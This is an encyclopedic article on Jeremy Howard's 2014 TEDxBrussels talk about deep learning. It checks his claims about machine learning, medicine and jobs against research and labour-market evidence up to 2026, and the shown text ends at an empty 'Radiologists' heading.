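# Jeremy Howard's 2014 TED talk on computers that can learn

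## The speaker, the event and the argument of the talk

*The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn* (2014) is a talk of about 19 minutes that Jeremy Howard, an Australian data scientist and entrepreneur, gave at the TEDxBrussels conference in December 2014. Howard told a general audience that a single technique, deep learning, had recently enabled computers to recognise what is in a picture, follow speech, and read and write sentences. He expected the technique to bring medical expertise to places with too few doctors and to take over much of the paid work in rich countries. He gave the talk eight years before the chatbot ChatGPT made such abilities familiar to the public, so his forecasts can be checked against later events.

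### The event, its date and its audience

Howard probably gave the talk on 1 December 2014 at TEDxBrussels, one of many local conferences that organisers run independently of TED, the American organisation that publishes short talks online. *TEDx Brussels* (2014), an advance announcement from the European Commission's research information service, CORDIS, lists the conference as a single day, 1 December, at the BOZAR arts centre. TED's page for the talk also gives December, but no day. Two other sources differ. A notice from BIEN, a network that promotes basic income, gives 6 December. *Deep Learning Algorithms and the “Machine Learning Revolution”*, a library cataloguer's post of 22 December 2014 on the legal blog Slaw, places the talk "last month", which would mean November. The conference programme also included the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides on unemployment in Europe.

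Howard's talk had 2,734,668 views on TED's page by April 2024. Its audience is larger than that, because the count excludes a separate TEDx upload and listeners of TED Radio Hour, which featured the talk in an episode on "The Digital Industrial Revolution".

Howard had spoken on similar subjects before. According to the speaker biography that accompanies the talk, he spoke on "Jobs for the Machines" at the World Economic Forum's 2014 annual meeting. In October 2014 he gave a seminar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE). *Machine Learning's Next Steps* (2014), MIT IDE's account of the seminar, describes the same opening story, several of the same examples and the same move from medicine to jobs as in the TED talk.

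### Howard's career to 2014

Howard studied philosophy at the University of Melbourne in the early 1990s. In his essay *What on earth is going on with AI?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he recalls studying the question of whether a machine that only manipulates symbols, picking the next word of a sentence, could ever understand the world. He decided that it could, but that nobody was likely to build anything so complex.

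At 19 Howard joined the consulting firm McKinsey, where he first heard of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function, loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells, with many internal numbers that a computer adjusts until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. In the mid-1990s, at another consulting firm, AT Kearney, he worked for a large bank that had specialised neural-network hardware and billions of rows of data. The networks helped the bank get better responses to its marketing, but they seemed "impossibly far away" from handling ordinary language, and Howard mostly used other methods for the next 15 years. He blamed a lack of data and computing power rather than the idea itself, and could not tell whether enough of either would arrive in his lifetime.

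Howard founded two companies, the email provider FastMail and the insurance-pricing firm Optimal Decisions Group, and sold both. According to MIT IDE, he ranked first in the world in data-science competitions in 2010 and 2011. He then became president and chief scientist of Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions. An organisation posts a problem and data, entrants submit predictions, and the site scores them against answers the entrants have not seen. This made Kaggle a good place to compare methods, because a fashionable technique still lost if it predicted badly.

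In 2011 and 2012 neural networks started winning machine-learning competitions, and they sometimes beat people at tasks such as recognising the contents of photographs. Howard took a year off to find out whether the change was real, interviewing dozens of people in universities and industry and running experiments. He first concluded that it was early but something might be shifting, and by 2014 he was convinced. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *fast.ai Deep Learning Courses and Research* (2019), that he had spent the year looking for the field where deep learning could do the most good soonest, and that he picked medicine because developing countries had roughly a tenth of the doctors they needed.

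Howard launched Enlitic, a San Francisco company, in August 2014 and led it as chief executive. Press coverage collected in Enlitic's *Can Big Data Improve Medical Diagnoses?* (2014) compares the company's aim to face recognition on Facebook, suggesting that similar software might find a cancer in an x-ray. MIT IDE says Howard left Kaggle that same month, but by his own account, which is probably more reliable, he spent a year on research between leaving Kaggle and founding Enlitic. When he spoke in Brussels, the company was about four months old, and he used part of the talk to demonstrate its software. He therefore had a commercial interest in the case he made for deep learning in medicine.

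### Machine learning and the checkers program

Howard opened with the difference between programming and machine learning. Ordinary programming requires a person to set out every step of a task, which is very difficult when nobody knows what the steps are. In machine learning, the computer instead learns to do the task from data or practice. His example was Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who wanted a computer to beat him at checkers (draughts) and had the machine play against itself until it could.

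Samuel's program chose its moves by looking several turns ahead, giving each position it reached a score, and working backwards on the assumption that both players would pick whatever was best for them. The score was a weighted sum:

score = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

Each p is a measurable property of the board, such as the number of squares a player can move to, and each c is the weight the program gives it. Samuel supplied the properties, and the program had to find the weights. According to the notes in an annotated edition of Samuel's 1959 paper, one version of the program changed its weights after every move while an opposing version kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If the changing version won, the program copied its weights to the other version. If not, the program altered the changing version at random and tried again. A separate procedure stored positions with their scores,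 so that when one came up again the program could in effect look further ahead.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in just 8 to 10 hours of machine play. Howard's argument depends on this result, which is sound.

Howard's statement that by 1962 the computer "had beaten the Connecticut state champion" is less reliable. The opponent was Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, whom IBM's newsletter described as a former state champion. According to a 1997 book by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, quoted at length in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966. The program beat him in a single game, which he lost by giving up the last piece guarding his back row on his sixteenth move. The program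 later made a mistake that would have allowed a draw, but Nealey missed it. In a six-game rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

The program did worse against stronger players. Schaeffer records that in 1966 it lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel's sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), gives a slightly different tally, in which the world champion won four postal games in 1965 and drew one hurried game across the board. Samuel conceded there that the program was "still unable to outplay checker masters". Howard could accurately have said that the program once beat a good local player who later became state champion. He was instead repeating a very old exaggeration, which Schaeffer believed had done real damage because researchers took checkers for a solved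 game and largely ignored it for more than 25 years.

Samuel's 1967 paper also helps to explain what was new about deep learning. Samuel counted his checkers program's inability to come up with new properties of the board among its "most glaring" defects. People still had to supply the list of properties, which left gaps, and he had made no progress on the problem. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn their own features from examples. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a network that starts with the pixels of a photograph can learn to detect edges, then shapes, then faces, without a programmer specifying any of these. The checkers program was therefore machine learning but not deep learning. In Brussels, Howard described deep learning as an algorithm inspired by the human brain, with "no theoretical limitations on what it can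 do", and said that it gets better with more data and computing time. He did not explain how it differed from machine learning like Samuel's.

### The talk from beginning to end

According to the time-coded transcript on Amara, a video-subtitling website, Howard spends the first three minutes on checkers and on commercial successes that the audience would know: Google's search engine, film recommendations on Netflix, IBM's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the first self-driving cars. He then introduces deep learning through a Kaggle drug-discovery contest that a team led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had won in two weeks with no background in chemistry or biology.

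From about the fourth minute to the tenth, Howard argues that computers can now listen, see, read and write. To show that they can listen, he plays a film in which a Microsoft researcher's English speech is translated into spoken Chinese. His examples of seeing range from German traffic signs to house numbers in France. For reading, he cites a program that can judge whether a sentence expresses approval or complaint. For writing, he cites new programs that can compose a caption for a photograph unlike any they have processed before. He admits that the captions are not yet as good as human ones, but expects them to be well past that level within about a year.

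Medicine takes up the next six and a half minutes, a third of the talk. After describing some research on cancer, Howard turns to his own company and demonstrates its method on pictures of cars, which he thinks everyone can understand. The task is to sort 1.5 million unlabelled photographs by camera angle. The software first groups pictures that look alike. A person then points out the meaningful groups, such as the fronts of cars, and corrects the software when it mixes up fronts and backs or left and right sides. The software learns from a couple of hundred such choices and sorts again. After several rounds it gets 62 percent of the pictures right, then 80 percent, and after 15 minutes 97 percent. Howard suggests that a pathologist or radiologist could train a diagnostic test in the same way. The demonstration shows clearly how the method works, but it is not evidence about diagnosis, where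 the right answer is much harder to see than in pictures of cars.

Howard presents this as a person and a computer working together, not one replacing the other. He then says that the job used to take a team of five or six people about seven years and now takes one person 15 minutes. Both descriptions are fair, and the rest of the talk is about the difficulty they raise, which is that a computer that helps one worker can leave less work for others. In medicine, Howard's answer is that the developing world has so few doctors that faster work means more patients treated, since training enough doctors to close the gap would take some 300 years.

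Howard has no such answer for the economy as a whole. With two and a half minutes left, he shows a map of the countries where services provide over 80 percent of jobs. Services include health care, teaching, transport and office work, and he says these are the things computers have just learned to do. He doubts that new occupations will make up for the lost jobs. Computers look "pretty dumb" for now, he says, but in five years they will be off the chart. In a later essay he called that guess a little over-optimistic. The Industrial Revolution also disrupted society, but it settled down once engines were doing all the work that engines could do. Howard expects no such levelling off this time, because the better computers become at intellectual work, the more they can help to build better computers. He closes by asking his listeners to start thinking now about how to adjust "our social structures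 and economic structures".

### What Howard left out

Howard does not say what the adjustment should be, and he mentions no tax, benefit, retraining scheme or regulation. He also does not discuss human extinction or rogue AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend and resists correction. Other writers have used the feedback loop to argue that people could lose control of such systems, but Howard uses it only to draw a conclusion about work. He presents Google, Facebook, Amazon and Baidu as examples of success and never raises the power that a few companies might gain by owning the technology.

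Some of these gaps probably reflect the format, since the whole warning had to fit into the last two and a half minutes. Howard said more about policy elsewhere. At MIT six weeks earlier he had called for discussions about "basic living wages and technological unemployment". In January 2015 he went further in Stephanie Slade's *Computers That Can Learn*, an interview for the magazine *Reason*. He worried most about a halfway stage at which half the world can no longer add economic value, and argued that societies would have to share out some wealth on a basis other than labour or capital. He was hopeful about what might follow that stage, and in an online discussion that the cataloguer at Slaw quoted, he imagined people in a world without scarcity spending their days on art, sport, philosophy and friends.

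In the interview with Slade, within weeks of the Brussels talk, Howard also named a risk other than unemployment. He said that in the longer term, very capable machines could do great harm if people misused them on purpose or misprogrammed them by accident. This falls short of a warning about rogue AI, because he placed the fault with the people in charge and did not mention extinction.

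## The talk's account of deep learning, checked against the research it cites

Howard took his evidence mainly from contests and papers of 2011 to 2014, and the achievements were real. But he was careless with some figures and tended to leave out the human work behind a result, such as labelling pictures or describing molecules in numbers. The omission matters because he used these examples to argue that people with no knowledge of a field could now build expert systems for it.

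### The Merck contest

In 2012 the drug company Merck sponsored a contest on Kaggle to predict how strongly molecules act on biological targets and how the body handles them. Chemists use such predictions to decide which compounds to test first. *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, which Ma, Sheridan and other Merck scientists wrote with one of the winners, describes 15 data sets of roughly 2,000 to 50,000 molecules each. Contestants received the results for the 75 percent of molecules that Merck had tested first, and had to predict the rest.

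The Toronto team's winning entry achieved an average R² of 0.49, compared with 0.42 for Merck's standard method. R² measures how closely predictions match the measured values, and a perfect score is 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the gain might not seem large, but say that in ten years they had seldom seen any method beat the standard one so consistently. Howard was right that the team beat both Merck and its academic rivals. The phrase "automatic drug discovery" overstates the task, since the contest produced better rankings of compounds but no drug.

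Howard stressed that nobody on the team had a background in chemistry or biology. They did not need one, because Merck had already turned each molecule into a long list of numbers recording, for example, which pairs of atoms it contained and how far apart they were. Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov (2014) point out in *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* that every contestant worked from the same lists. Merck had also disguised what the numbers stood for, to protect its compounds, so a chemist would have had little chance to use special knowledge.

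Some smaller details also need adjusting. Hinton's student George Dahl led the team, and the winning entry combined deep learning with two other methods, although deep learning contributed most. The blog Mind Hacks (2012) records that the team entered late, which fits Howard's "two weeks" but does not confirm it. Sepp Hochreiter, a machine-learning researcher in Linz, thought the contest used unrealistically little data. Merck's scientists disagreed and later tested deep learning on 15 more data sets, one with over 300,000 molecules. Deep learning beat their standard method on most of the sets they studied.

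### Traffic signs and ImageNet

Howard told his audience that computers could see better than people by 2011, and that software in a German traffic-sign contest was "about twice as good as people". The winners had made the same claim. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reported beating humans by a factor of two. The contest's organisers measured human performance on the same 12,630 test images, each cropped closely around a single sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, give these results:

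| Entrant | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Winning group of neural networks | 99.46% | 0.54% |
| Best person | 99.22% | 0.78% |
| Average of 32 people | 98.84% | 1.16% |
| Second-best software | 98.31% | 1.69% |

The average person made about twice as many errors as the winning software, so Howard's figure is correct. The best person made only 1.4 times as many and beat all the other software. Howard relied on the contest's (GTSRB's) public leaderboard, which lists only the average human score.

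The larger claim about seeing does not follow. The software only had to choose among 43 kinds of sign and never had to find one in a street. Many of the images were tiny or blurred, and the best person made no mistakes on signs more than 45 pixels across. One overexposed sign caused over 15 percent of the winning software's errors, although people easily recognise that type of sign by its diamond shape.

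ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, provided a broader test. In its annual contest, software sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and gets five guesses per picture. The error rate is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong. Hinton's team won in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next-best team. Howard said the rate had fallen to six percent by 2014, "better than people, again".

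Howard's claim that computers had surpassed people at recognising images was wrong when he made it. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), which appeared about three months before the talk, the 2014 winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error rate of 6.7 percent. On a sample of 1,500 pictures it got 6.8 percent wrong, while a person who had practised on 500 others got 5.1 percent wrong. GoogLeNet did beat a second person, who had practised on only 100 pictures and got 12.0 percent wrong on a smaller sample.

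Howard was only about two months early. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error of 4.94 percent, the first below the human 5.1. The paper warned that this "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and the pattern of mistakes supports that warning. More than a third of the practised person's errors came from confusing similar things, such as the 120 or so breeds of dog, and about a quarter from not knowing that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble than the person did with small or thin objects and with photographs altered by a colour filter.

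According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), by 2017 the winning error was 2.25 percent and the organisers retired the task. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) used a fairer scoring system that accepts several correct labels for one picture. The best models beat the best person overall, but the person was still slightly ahead on inanimate objects.

### The cat network

Howard said that in 2012 Google had an algorithm watch YouTube videos on "16,000 computers for a month", and that it independently learned about people and cats. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) reports that the experiment used 1,000 computers for three days. Those computers had 16,000 processor cores in total, which probably explains the mistake. Together, Howard's two figures overstate the computer time 160-fold.

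The network processed 10 million still frames, one from each video, rather than watching the videos themselves. The frames were unlabelled, and for each one the network had to produce a compact description from which it could rebuild the picture. To search the trained network for single units that responded more strongly to some things than to others, the researchers then needed a separate set of pictures that people had already labelled.

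The best unit for cats separated cat faces from other pictures with 74.8 percent accuracy. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored 64.8 percent. The best unit for human faces reached 81.7 percent, which fell to 72.5 percent when the researchers removed pictures with faces from the training data. The network had clearly learned something about faces and cats without labels, which was new and surprising, but the statistical result was modest, and calling it a concept of a cat makes it sound like understanding.

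Howard added that this is much like human learning, because people learn what things are for themselves. Le and colleagues concluded more cautiously that a baby could in principle learn to group faces without guidance. When they trained their network to name 22,000 kinds of object, it got 15.8 percent right. The same network got 13.6 percent without first learning from unlabelled pictures, so most of its ability came from labelled ones. The traffic-sign and ImageNet winners, the most accurate systems in Howard's talk, also learned from pictures that people had labelled.

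### Reading Chinese and writing captions

Howard was less precise about language. He said that a Swiss system could read Chinese at about the level of a native speaker, though none of its makers knew the language. The system, built by the team that won the traffic-sign contest, sorted images of single handwritten characters into 3,755 classes with an error rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best earlier software. It matched shapes to characters, which a person can also learn to do without understanding Chinese. Cireşan and colleagues did not claim that it could follow a sentence.

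Howard reported that people preferred the computer's caption for a photograph to a human's a quarter of the time. The system was two weeks old, and he expected such programs to be "well past human performance" within about a year. Programs were still behind people in a 2015 public captioning contest that used Microsoft's COCO collection of photographs. Judges rated the best programs' captions as equal to or better than a human's only about a quarter of the time. They rated captions by other people that highly nearly two thirds of the time.

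The leading programs did beat people in that contest on some automatic scores, which are based on how many words and phrases a caption shares with human-written examples. A program can score well by writing safe, typical sentences, even when it misses what matters in the picture. Software that describes photographs fluently is now common, so Howard was right about where the technology was heading, though he expected it much too early.

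### "No theoretical limitations"

Howard said in Brussels that deep learning has no theoretical limits because it is inspired by the brain. That is a poor argument, since a system inspired by the brain need not have the brain's abilities. He gave a better one in a 2015 World Economic Forum interview, *How will deep learning change the industrial economy?*, where he referred to a mathematical proof that deep learning can model anything that can be modelled, given enough computing capacity and data.

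He probably meant the universal approximation theorem, which the mathematician George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. It concerns networks with a single middle layer of N units:

g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the input, σ is a fixed S-shaped function, and training adjusts the other numbers. The theorem applies to any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any margin of error, however small, some N and some choice of the adjustable numbers keep g(x) within that margin of f(x) for every input in the set.

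This proves that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small enough to build or that training will find the right numbers from a limited set of examples. The property is not unique to deep learning. Polynomials have had a similar guarantee since 1885, and that does not imply that they can learn tasks such as driving.

Kaiming He and colleagues found that training can fail to reach a solution even when one exists. They trained a 30-layer network twice, changing the method used to set the scale of its random starting weights. The network learned with their own method, but with an established one it stalled completely, and more training did not help. Howard conceded another practical limit in the 2015 interview, saying that deep learning could not yet use logic to make sense of something unexpected in an image.

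His other general claim, that deep learning improves with more data and computing time, has held up much better. As a general rule, it described the field's next decade very well, though it was never true of every system. When Cireşan and colleagues increased their group of networks for reading handwritten digits from 35 to 60, the error rose from 0.23 to 0.24 percent.

Researchers at OpenAI quantified the rule in 2020. They measured a language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and found that it fell smoothly as computation increased over many orders of magnitude. Loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Howard had told his interviewer in 2015 to expect "increasing returns from larger networks", but by this measure the returns diminish.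 A small fall in loss can still bring a large gain in useful ability, so the formula does not refute his optimism about what such systems would be able to do.

A language model's performance depends on how much text it is trained on as well as its size. In 2022 Google's DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on more than four times as much text. The smaller model did better with about the same amount of computation.

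### The car-photo demonstration

The demonstration with 1.5 million car photographs came from Howard's own company, so no published paper supports it, but its method was sensible. The network turned each photograph into about 16,000 numbers, the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, where similar pictures were close together. People cannot see such a space directly, so the software displayed two-dimensional projections of it and rotated them in search of visible clusters.

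The operator had to recognise which clusters were meaningful. When the left and right sides of cars overlapped, for instance, the operator asked for a new projection that separated them. Once the software was sorting 62 percent of the pictures correctly, the operator could check them for mistakes and approve them in large blocks, which raised the figure to 80 percent. Finding the remaining errors and working out why the software had made them raised it to 97 percent.

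This is a good division of labour because the software can compare more pictures than a person could look at, while the person decides which differences matter. Nothing in the photographs makes camera angle more important than colour or make. In an online discussion quoted by Slaw, Howard said the person would give "higher and higher level instructions" as the computer took over more of the work. The operator had to make only a couple of hundred choices by hand, probably because the network had already learned useful features from other pictures. Howard described this kind of reuse, called transfer learning, in the 2015 interview.

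Howard's figure of 97 percent accuracy is harder to assess because the photographs had no labels at the start and he did not explain how he arrived at it. Even at that rate, 45,000 of the 1.5 million photographs would be wrong. His comparison with five or six people working for seven years, or 35 to 42 working years in total, also looks too high for sorting cars. The people who took the ImageNet test managed about one picture a minute on a much harder task, and at that pace one person could sort 1.5 million pictures in 12 or 13 working years. He may have meant the time it takes to develop a medical test.

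The car-sorting demonstration is weak evidence that the same method would work for diagnosis. Anyone can see at a glance whether a photograph shows the front of a car, so the operator's corrections are quick and reliable. A radiologist looking at a shadow on a lung may need a biopsy, or months of follow-up, to find out what it is, and software trained on the radiologist's uncertain judgments will learn any mistakes in them.

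Diseases are also rare, which makes a figure like 97 percent much less impressive. Suppose 100 patients in 10,000 have a disease, and a test is right 97 percent of the time for both the sick and the healthy. It will correctly flag 97 sick patients and wrongly flag 297 healthy ones, so about three out of four positive results will be false.

### The medical claims and Enlitic

Howard's strongest medical example was a Stanford system that, he said, predicted the survival of cancer patients better than pathologists and discovered that the cells around a cancer matter as much as the cancer cells themselves. The system was C-Path, which its makers tested on breast cancer and published in 2011. It did find that features of the surrounding tissue helped to predict survival, but it did not use deep learning. Its designers specified thousands of measurements, such as the size and shape of cell nuclei,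 and a standard statistical method found a weight for each. This is closer to Samuel's checkers program, where people chose the properties and the machine found the weights, than to the networks Howard was praising.

Howard accurately called C-Path a "machine learning-based system", but few people in the audience could have known that it did not use deep learning, the subject of the talk. He also said that the surrounding cells matter "in making a diagnosis", but the study concerned survival after diagnosis. His next example was a deep-learning system that marked cancerous areas of tissue and, he said, used no medical expertise. Such systems usually learn from slides that pathologists have already marked, so the training data contains expert knowledge, as it did in the Merck contest.

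To show why this mattered, Howard cited a World Economic Forum figure of a 10- to 20-fold shortage of physicians in the developing world, which he said would take about 300 years of training to fix. A shortage that large is plausible for the poorest countries when measured against the number of doctors per person in rich ones, but it is much too large for middle-income countries such as China or Brazil.

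The 300-year estimate depends heavily on an assumption Howard did not mention, that countries will hardly expand their medical schools. For a tenfold or twentyfold increase to take that long, the number of doctors would have to grow only about 0.8 to 1 percent a year faster than the need for them. If it grew 3 percent a year faster, the gap would close in roughly 80 to 100 years, which is still long enough to support Howard's point.

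The demonstration's fifteen minutes of training did not include assembling the data, which soon became an obstacle for Enlitic, the company that was meant to help. In the 2015 interview, Howard said that most of the time in medical work went into assembling data with enough examples of each disease, not into training the model. The scans existed, but they were spread across thousands of separate hospital networks and protected by privacy rules. Enlitic was trying to get access to them through research agreements.

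Howard left Enlitic in 2016 and co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning. Under later managers, Enlitic moved away from diagnosis, and its main business became software that standardises the descriptions hospitals attach to their scans. Howard had complained about untidy hospital data in 2015. Enlitic listed its shares on the Australian stock exchange in December 2023.

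## The warning about jobs and the record up to 2026

Howard gave his argument about jobs only in outline. Written out from the transcript on Amara, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the countries marked in blue on his map, services provide over 80 percent of employment.
2. Service work consists of seeing, reading, listening and writing.
3. Computers have just learned to do these things.
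4. Most of the paid work in rich countries is therefore work that computers can do.

The first premise is roughly right, and the second is wrong as stated. The third was premature in 2014, as the image and captioning contests showed, but it is much closer to the truth now. Even if all three were true, it would not follow that most people would lose their jobs.

### How much work the argument covers

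World Bank figures for 2014, reproduced on the statistics site HistorySaid's page *Iceland*, do not quite support the map. The United States and Britain are just under 80 percent. Only a dozen countries and territories are above 80 percent, most of them small, and one of them, Djibouti, is not rich. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Sector employment shifts around the world* (2012) gives 81.1 percent for both the United States and Britain in 2011. The agency's *Charting International Labor Comparisons* (2012) also has the Netherlands above 80 percent in 2010. Howard could have drawn an accurate map from these sources.

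He then extended the figure to 80 percent of employment "in the developed world", which neither set of statistics supports. Germany, Japan and South Korea were all around 70 percent. The 2025 figures below come from a companion page on the same site, *OECD*.

| Share of employment in services | US agency, 2011 | World Bank, 2014 | World Bank, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81.1% | 78.4% | 79.6% |
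| United Kingdom | 81.1% | 79.8% | 83.2% |
| Germany | 71.4% | 70.5% | 73.0% |
| Japan | 71.3% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| South Korea | 69.4% | 69.0% | 71.5% |

The share has risen in all five countries since the talk. If computers had been eliminating service jobs faster than factory and farm jobs, it should have fallen.

The second premise is the weaker one. Services include everything outside farming and industry, so they cover nurses, cooks, cleaners and hairdressers, who spend much of the day handling things and people. At the World Economic Forum in January 2014, Howard had shown the same map but added that 55 percent of US employment is information processing, according to *Jeremy Howard at Davos*, a transcript of that talk. He gave no source for the figure, but "information processing" describes the work he had in mind far better than "services" does, and more than half of all jobs is still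 enough for a serious warning.

### From tasks to jobs

A job usually combines several tasks, and a machine that takes over one of them may leave an employer needing fewer people, the same number or more. Suppose a hospital has 10 radiologists who each read 40 scans a day, spending half their time searching for suspicious spots and half deciding what the spots are. If software takes over all the searching, each radiologist can read 80 scans a day. The hospital then needs only five radiologists to read the same 400 scans. If quicker reading leads doctors to order 800 scans a day, it needs all 10, and if they order 1,000, it has to hire more.

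More generally, if software takes over a share s of working time, employment holds steady only when demand grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Demand has to double if half the time is automated and grow tenfold if 90 percent is. If all of it is automated, no growth in demand is enough. Howard's conclusion is therefore doubtful while automation is partial, but becomes much stronger as automation nears completion. He relied on growing demand in his argument about doctors in poor countries, but did not consider whether it might also protect jobs in other services.

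### Howard's answers to three objections

Howard expected his audience to object that new jobs would replace the old ones. He answered that the obvious new job, data scientist, would not employ many people, because the work goes so quickly that one person had built all four systems on his slide. Data scientist was a poor example. Official US statistics had no separate category for the job in 2014, and by 2023 the country had more than 200,000 data scientists.

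Howard also asked what the new jobs would be. People have rarely been able to predict new jobs, but the jobs have come anyway. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, farming fell from 34 percent of South Korean employment in 1980 to 6.4 percent in 2011, while services rose from 37.3 to 69.4 percent. The economist David Autor and colleagues have estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

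Howard's better point is that the past may be a bad guide. Korean farm workers moved into work that machines could not yet do. He believed that people improve gradually while deep learning improves exponentially. If so, computers might learn the new jobs before displaced workers could. Much of the disagreement about AI and employment is about whether he was right, and evidence from earlier technologies cannot settle it.

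The second objection was that society had survived the Industrial Revolution. Howard replied that AI, unlike engines, would never level off. At Davos he had described the Industrial Revolution more harshly, saying that for decades afterwards 80 percent of workers were much worse off and lacked a basic living wage. The economic historian Robert Allen's estimates for Britain are less bleak. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. The typical worker therefore gained very little for two generations, which still supports Howard's argument.

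Even if AI never stops improving, employers may take a long time to use it. Electric motors did not supply most of the power in American factories until about forty years after the first power stations, partly because owners had to rebuild the factories around the motors. Software spreads faster than motors, but a hospital or a law firm still has to reorganise its work, and someone has to take responsibility for mistakes.

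Howard said some people dismissed the subject because computers cannot really think, feel or understand poetry. He replied "So what?", and this is his strongest answer, because an employer pays for a finished report whether or not its writer really thinks. He still held this view in March 2026. In *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, an interview with Tim Scarfe of the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*, he said that pretended intelligence is as good as the real thing wherever the pretence works. But he added, as he had not in 2014, that the pretence stops working, often abruptly, when a task is unlike anything in the system's training data.

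### The productivity claim

Howard said the effects had already begun, and that over the previous 25 years capital productivity had increased while labour productivity had been flat or even slightly down. He had it the wrong way round. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Preliminary Multifactor Productivity Trends* (2015), which covers US private business outside farming, output per hour worked rose 69 percent between 1989 and 2014, while output per unit of capital, such as buildings, machines and software, fell 12 percent. The agency's revised figures, in *Multifactor productivity increases at 0.7 percent annual rate in 2014* (2016), put the rise in output per hour at about 67 percent. Growth in output per hour had slowed to under 1 percent a year by 2011, which may have given him the impression that labour productivity was flat.

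Howard's claim that labour productivity had been flat for twenty-five years would not have supported his warning about jobs even if it had been correct. When machines replace workers, fewer people produce the same output, so output per hour rises. Flat productivity would suggest that machines were replacing hardly anyone.

He probably had another statistic in mind. At Davos he had said that median income had been flat for 15 years while productivity kept rising. That is a fair description of the United States, where the median household earned less after inflation in 2013 than in 1999. This is evidence that ordinary households were not sharing in growth, but trade, the 2008 recession and the rising cost of health insurance all contributed. Deep learning cannot have contributed much, since few businesses used it before 2012.

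### The five-year forecast

Howard predicted that computers would be "off this chart" in five years, but he named no test, so the prediction is hard to judge. On any reasonable reading, it had failed by December 2019. By then, programs could beat the best Go players and OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph, but neither could do an office worker's job, and US unemployment was about 3.5 percent.

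In *What on earth is going on with AI?*, Howard put the turning point at GPT-4 in 2023, which he thought had reached roughly the level he had predicted, outperforming many people at many tasks. This came more than three years later than his five-year forecast, but many researchers in 2014 would have thought even 2023 absurdly early, so the forecast holds up well as a judgement about technology.

Howard's forecast about work has been less accurate. According to MIT IDE's account of his October 2014 seminar, he expected computers to displace workers over the following decade. In October 2024, at the end of that decade, US unemployment was 4.1 percent. Howard complained in the essay that he had seen no significant progress in nearly ten years on the problems he had raised. One likely reason is that governments had very little displacement to respond to until 2023.

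### Employment since the arrival of chatbots

The overall figures still do not look like the future Howard described. US unemployment was 5.6 percent in the month of his talk. It was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026). However, hiring had stalled, and the unemployment rate leaves out people who stay in education or stop looking because nobody is hiring.

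The best evidence for Howard's warning concerns workers at the start of their careers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen first examined this in 2025, using records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of Americans. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment in each age group from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for firm-wide changes. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

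In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was still 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find displacement across the workforce.

*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found a similar pattern in France, where job protection is much stronger. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. French employers seem to be leaving junior posts unfilled rather than dismissing staff.

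A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics (November 2026) in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy was hurting young Canadians generally. A general slump cannot easily explain the American and French results, because both compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones. But the most exposed occupations include software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so some of the gap may be unrelated to AI.

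These studies support Howard on which jobs would suffer, since the losses are concentrated in work that is largely reading and writing. But he warned about most of the paid work in rich countries, and so far the measurable harm has been limited to one age group in some occupations, mainly through reduced hiring.

### Radiologists

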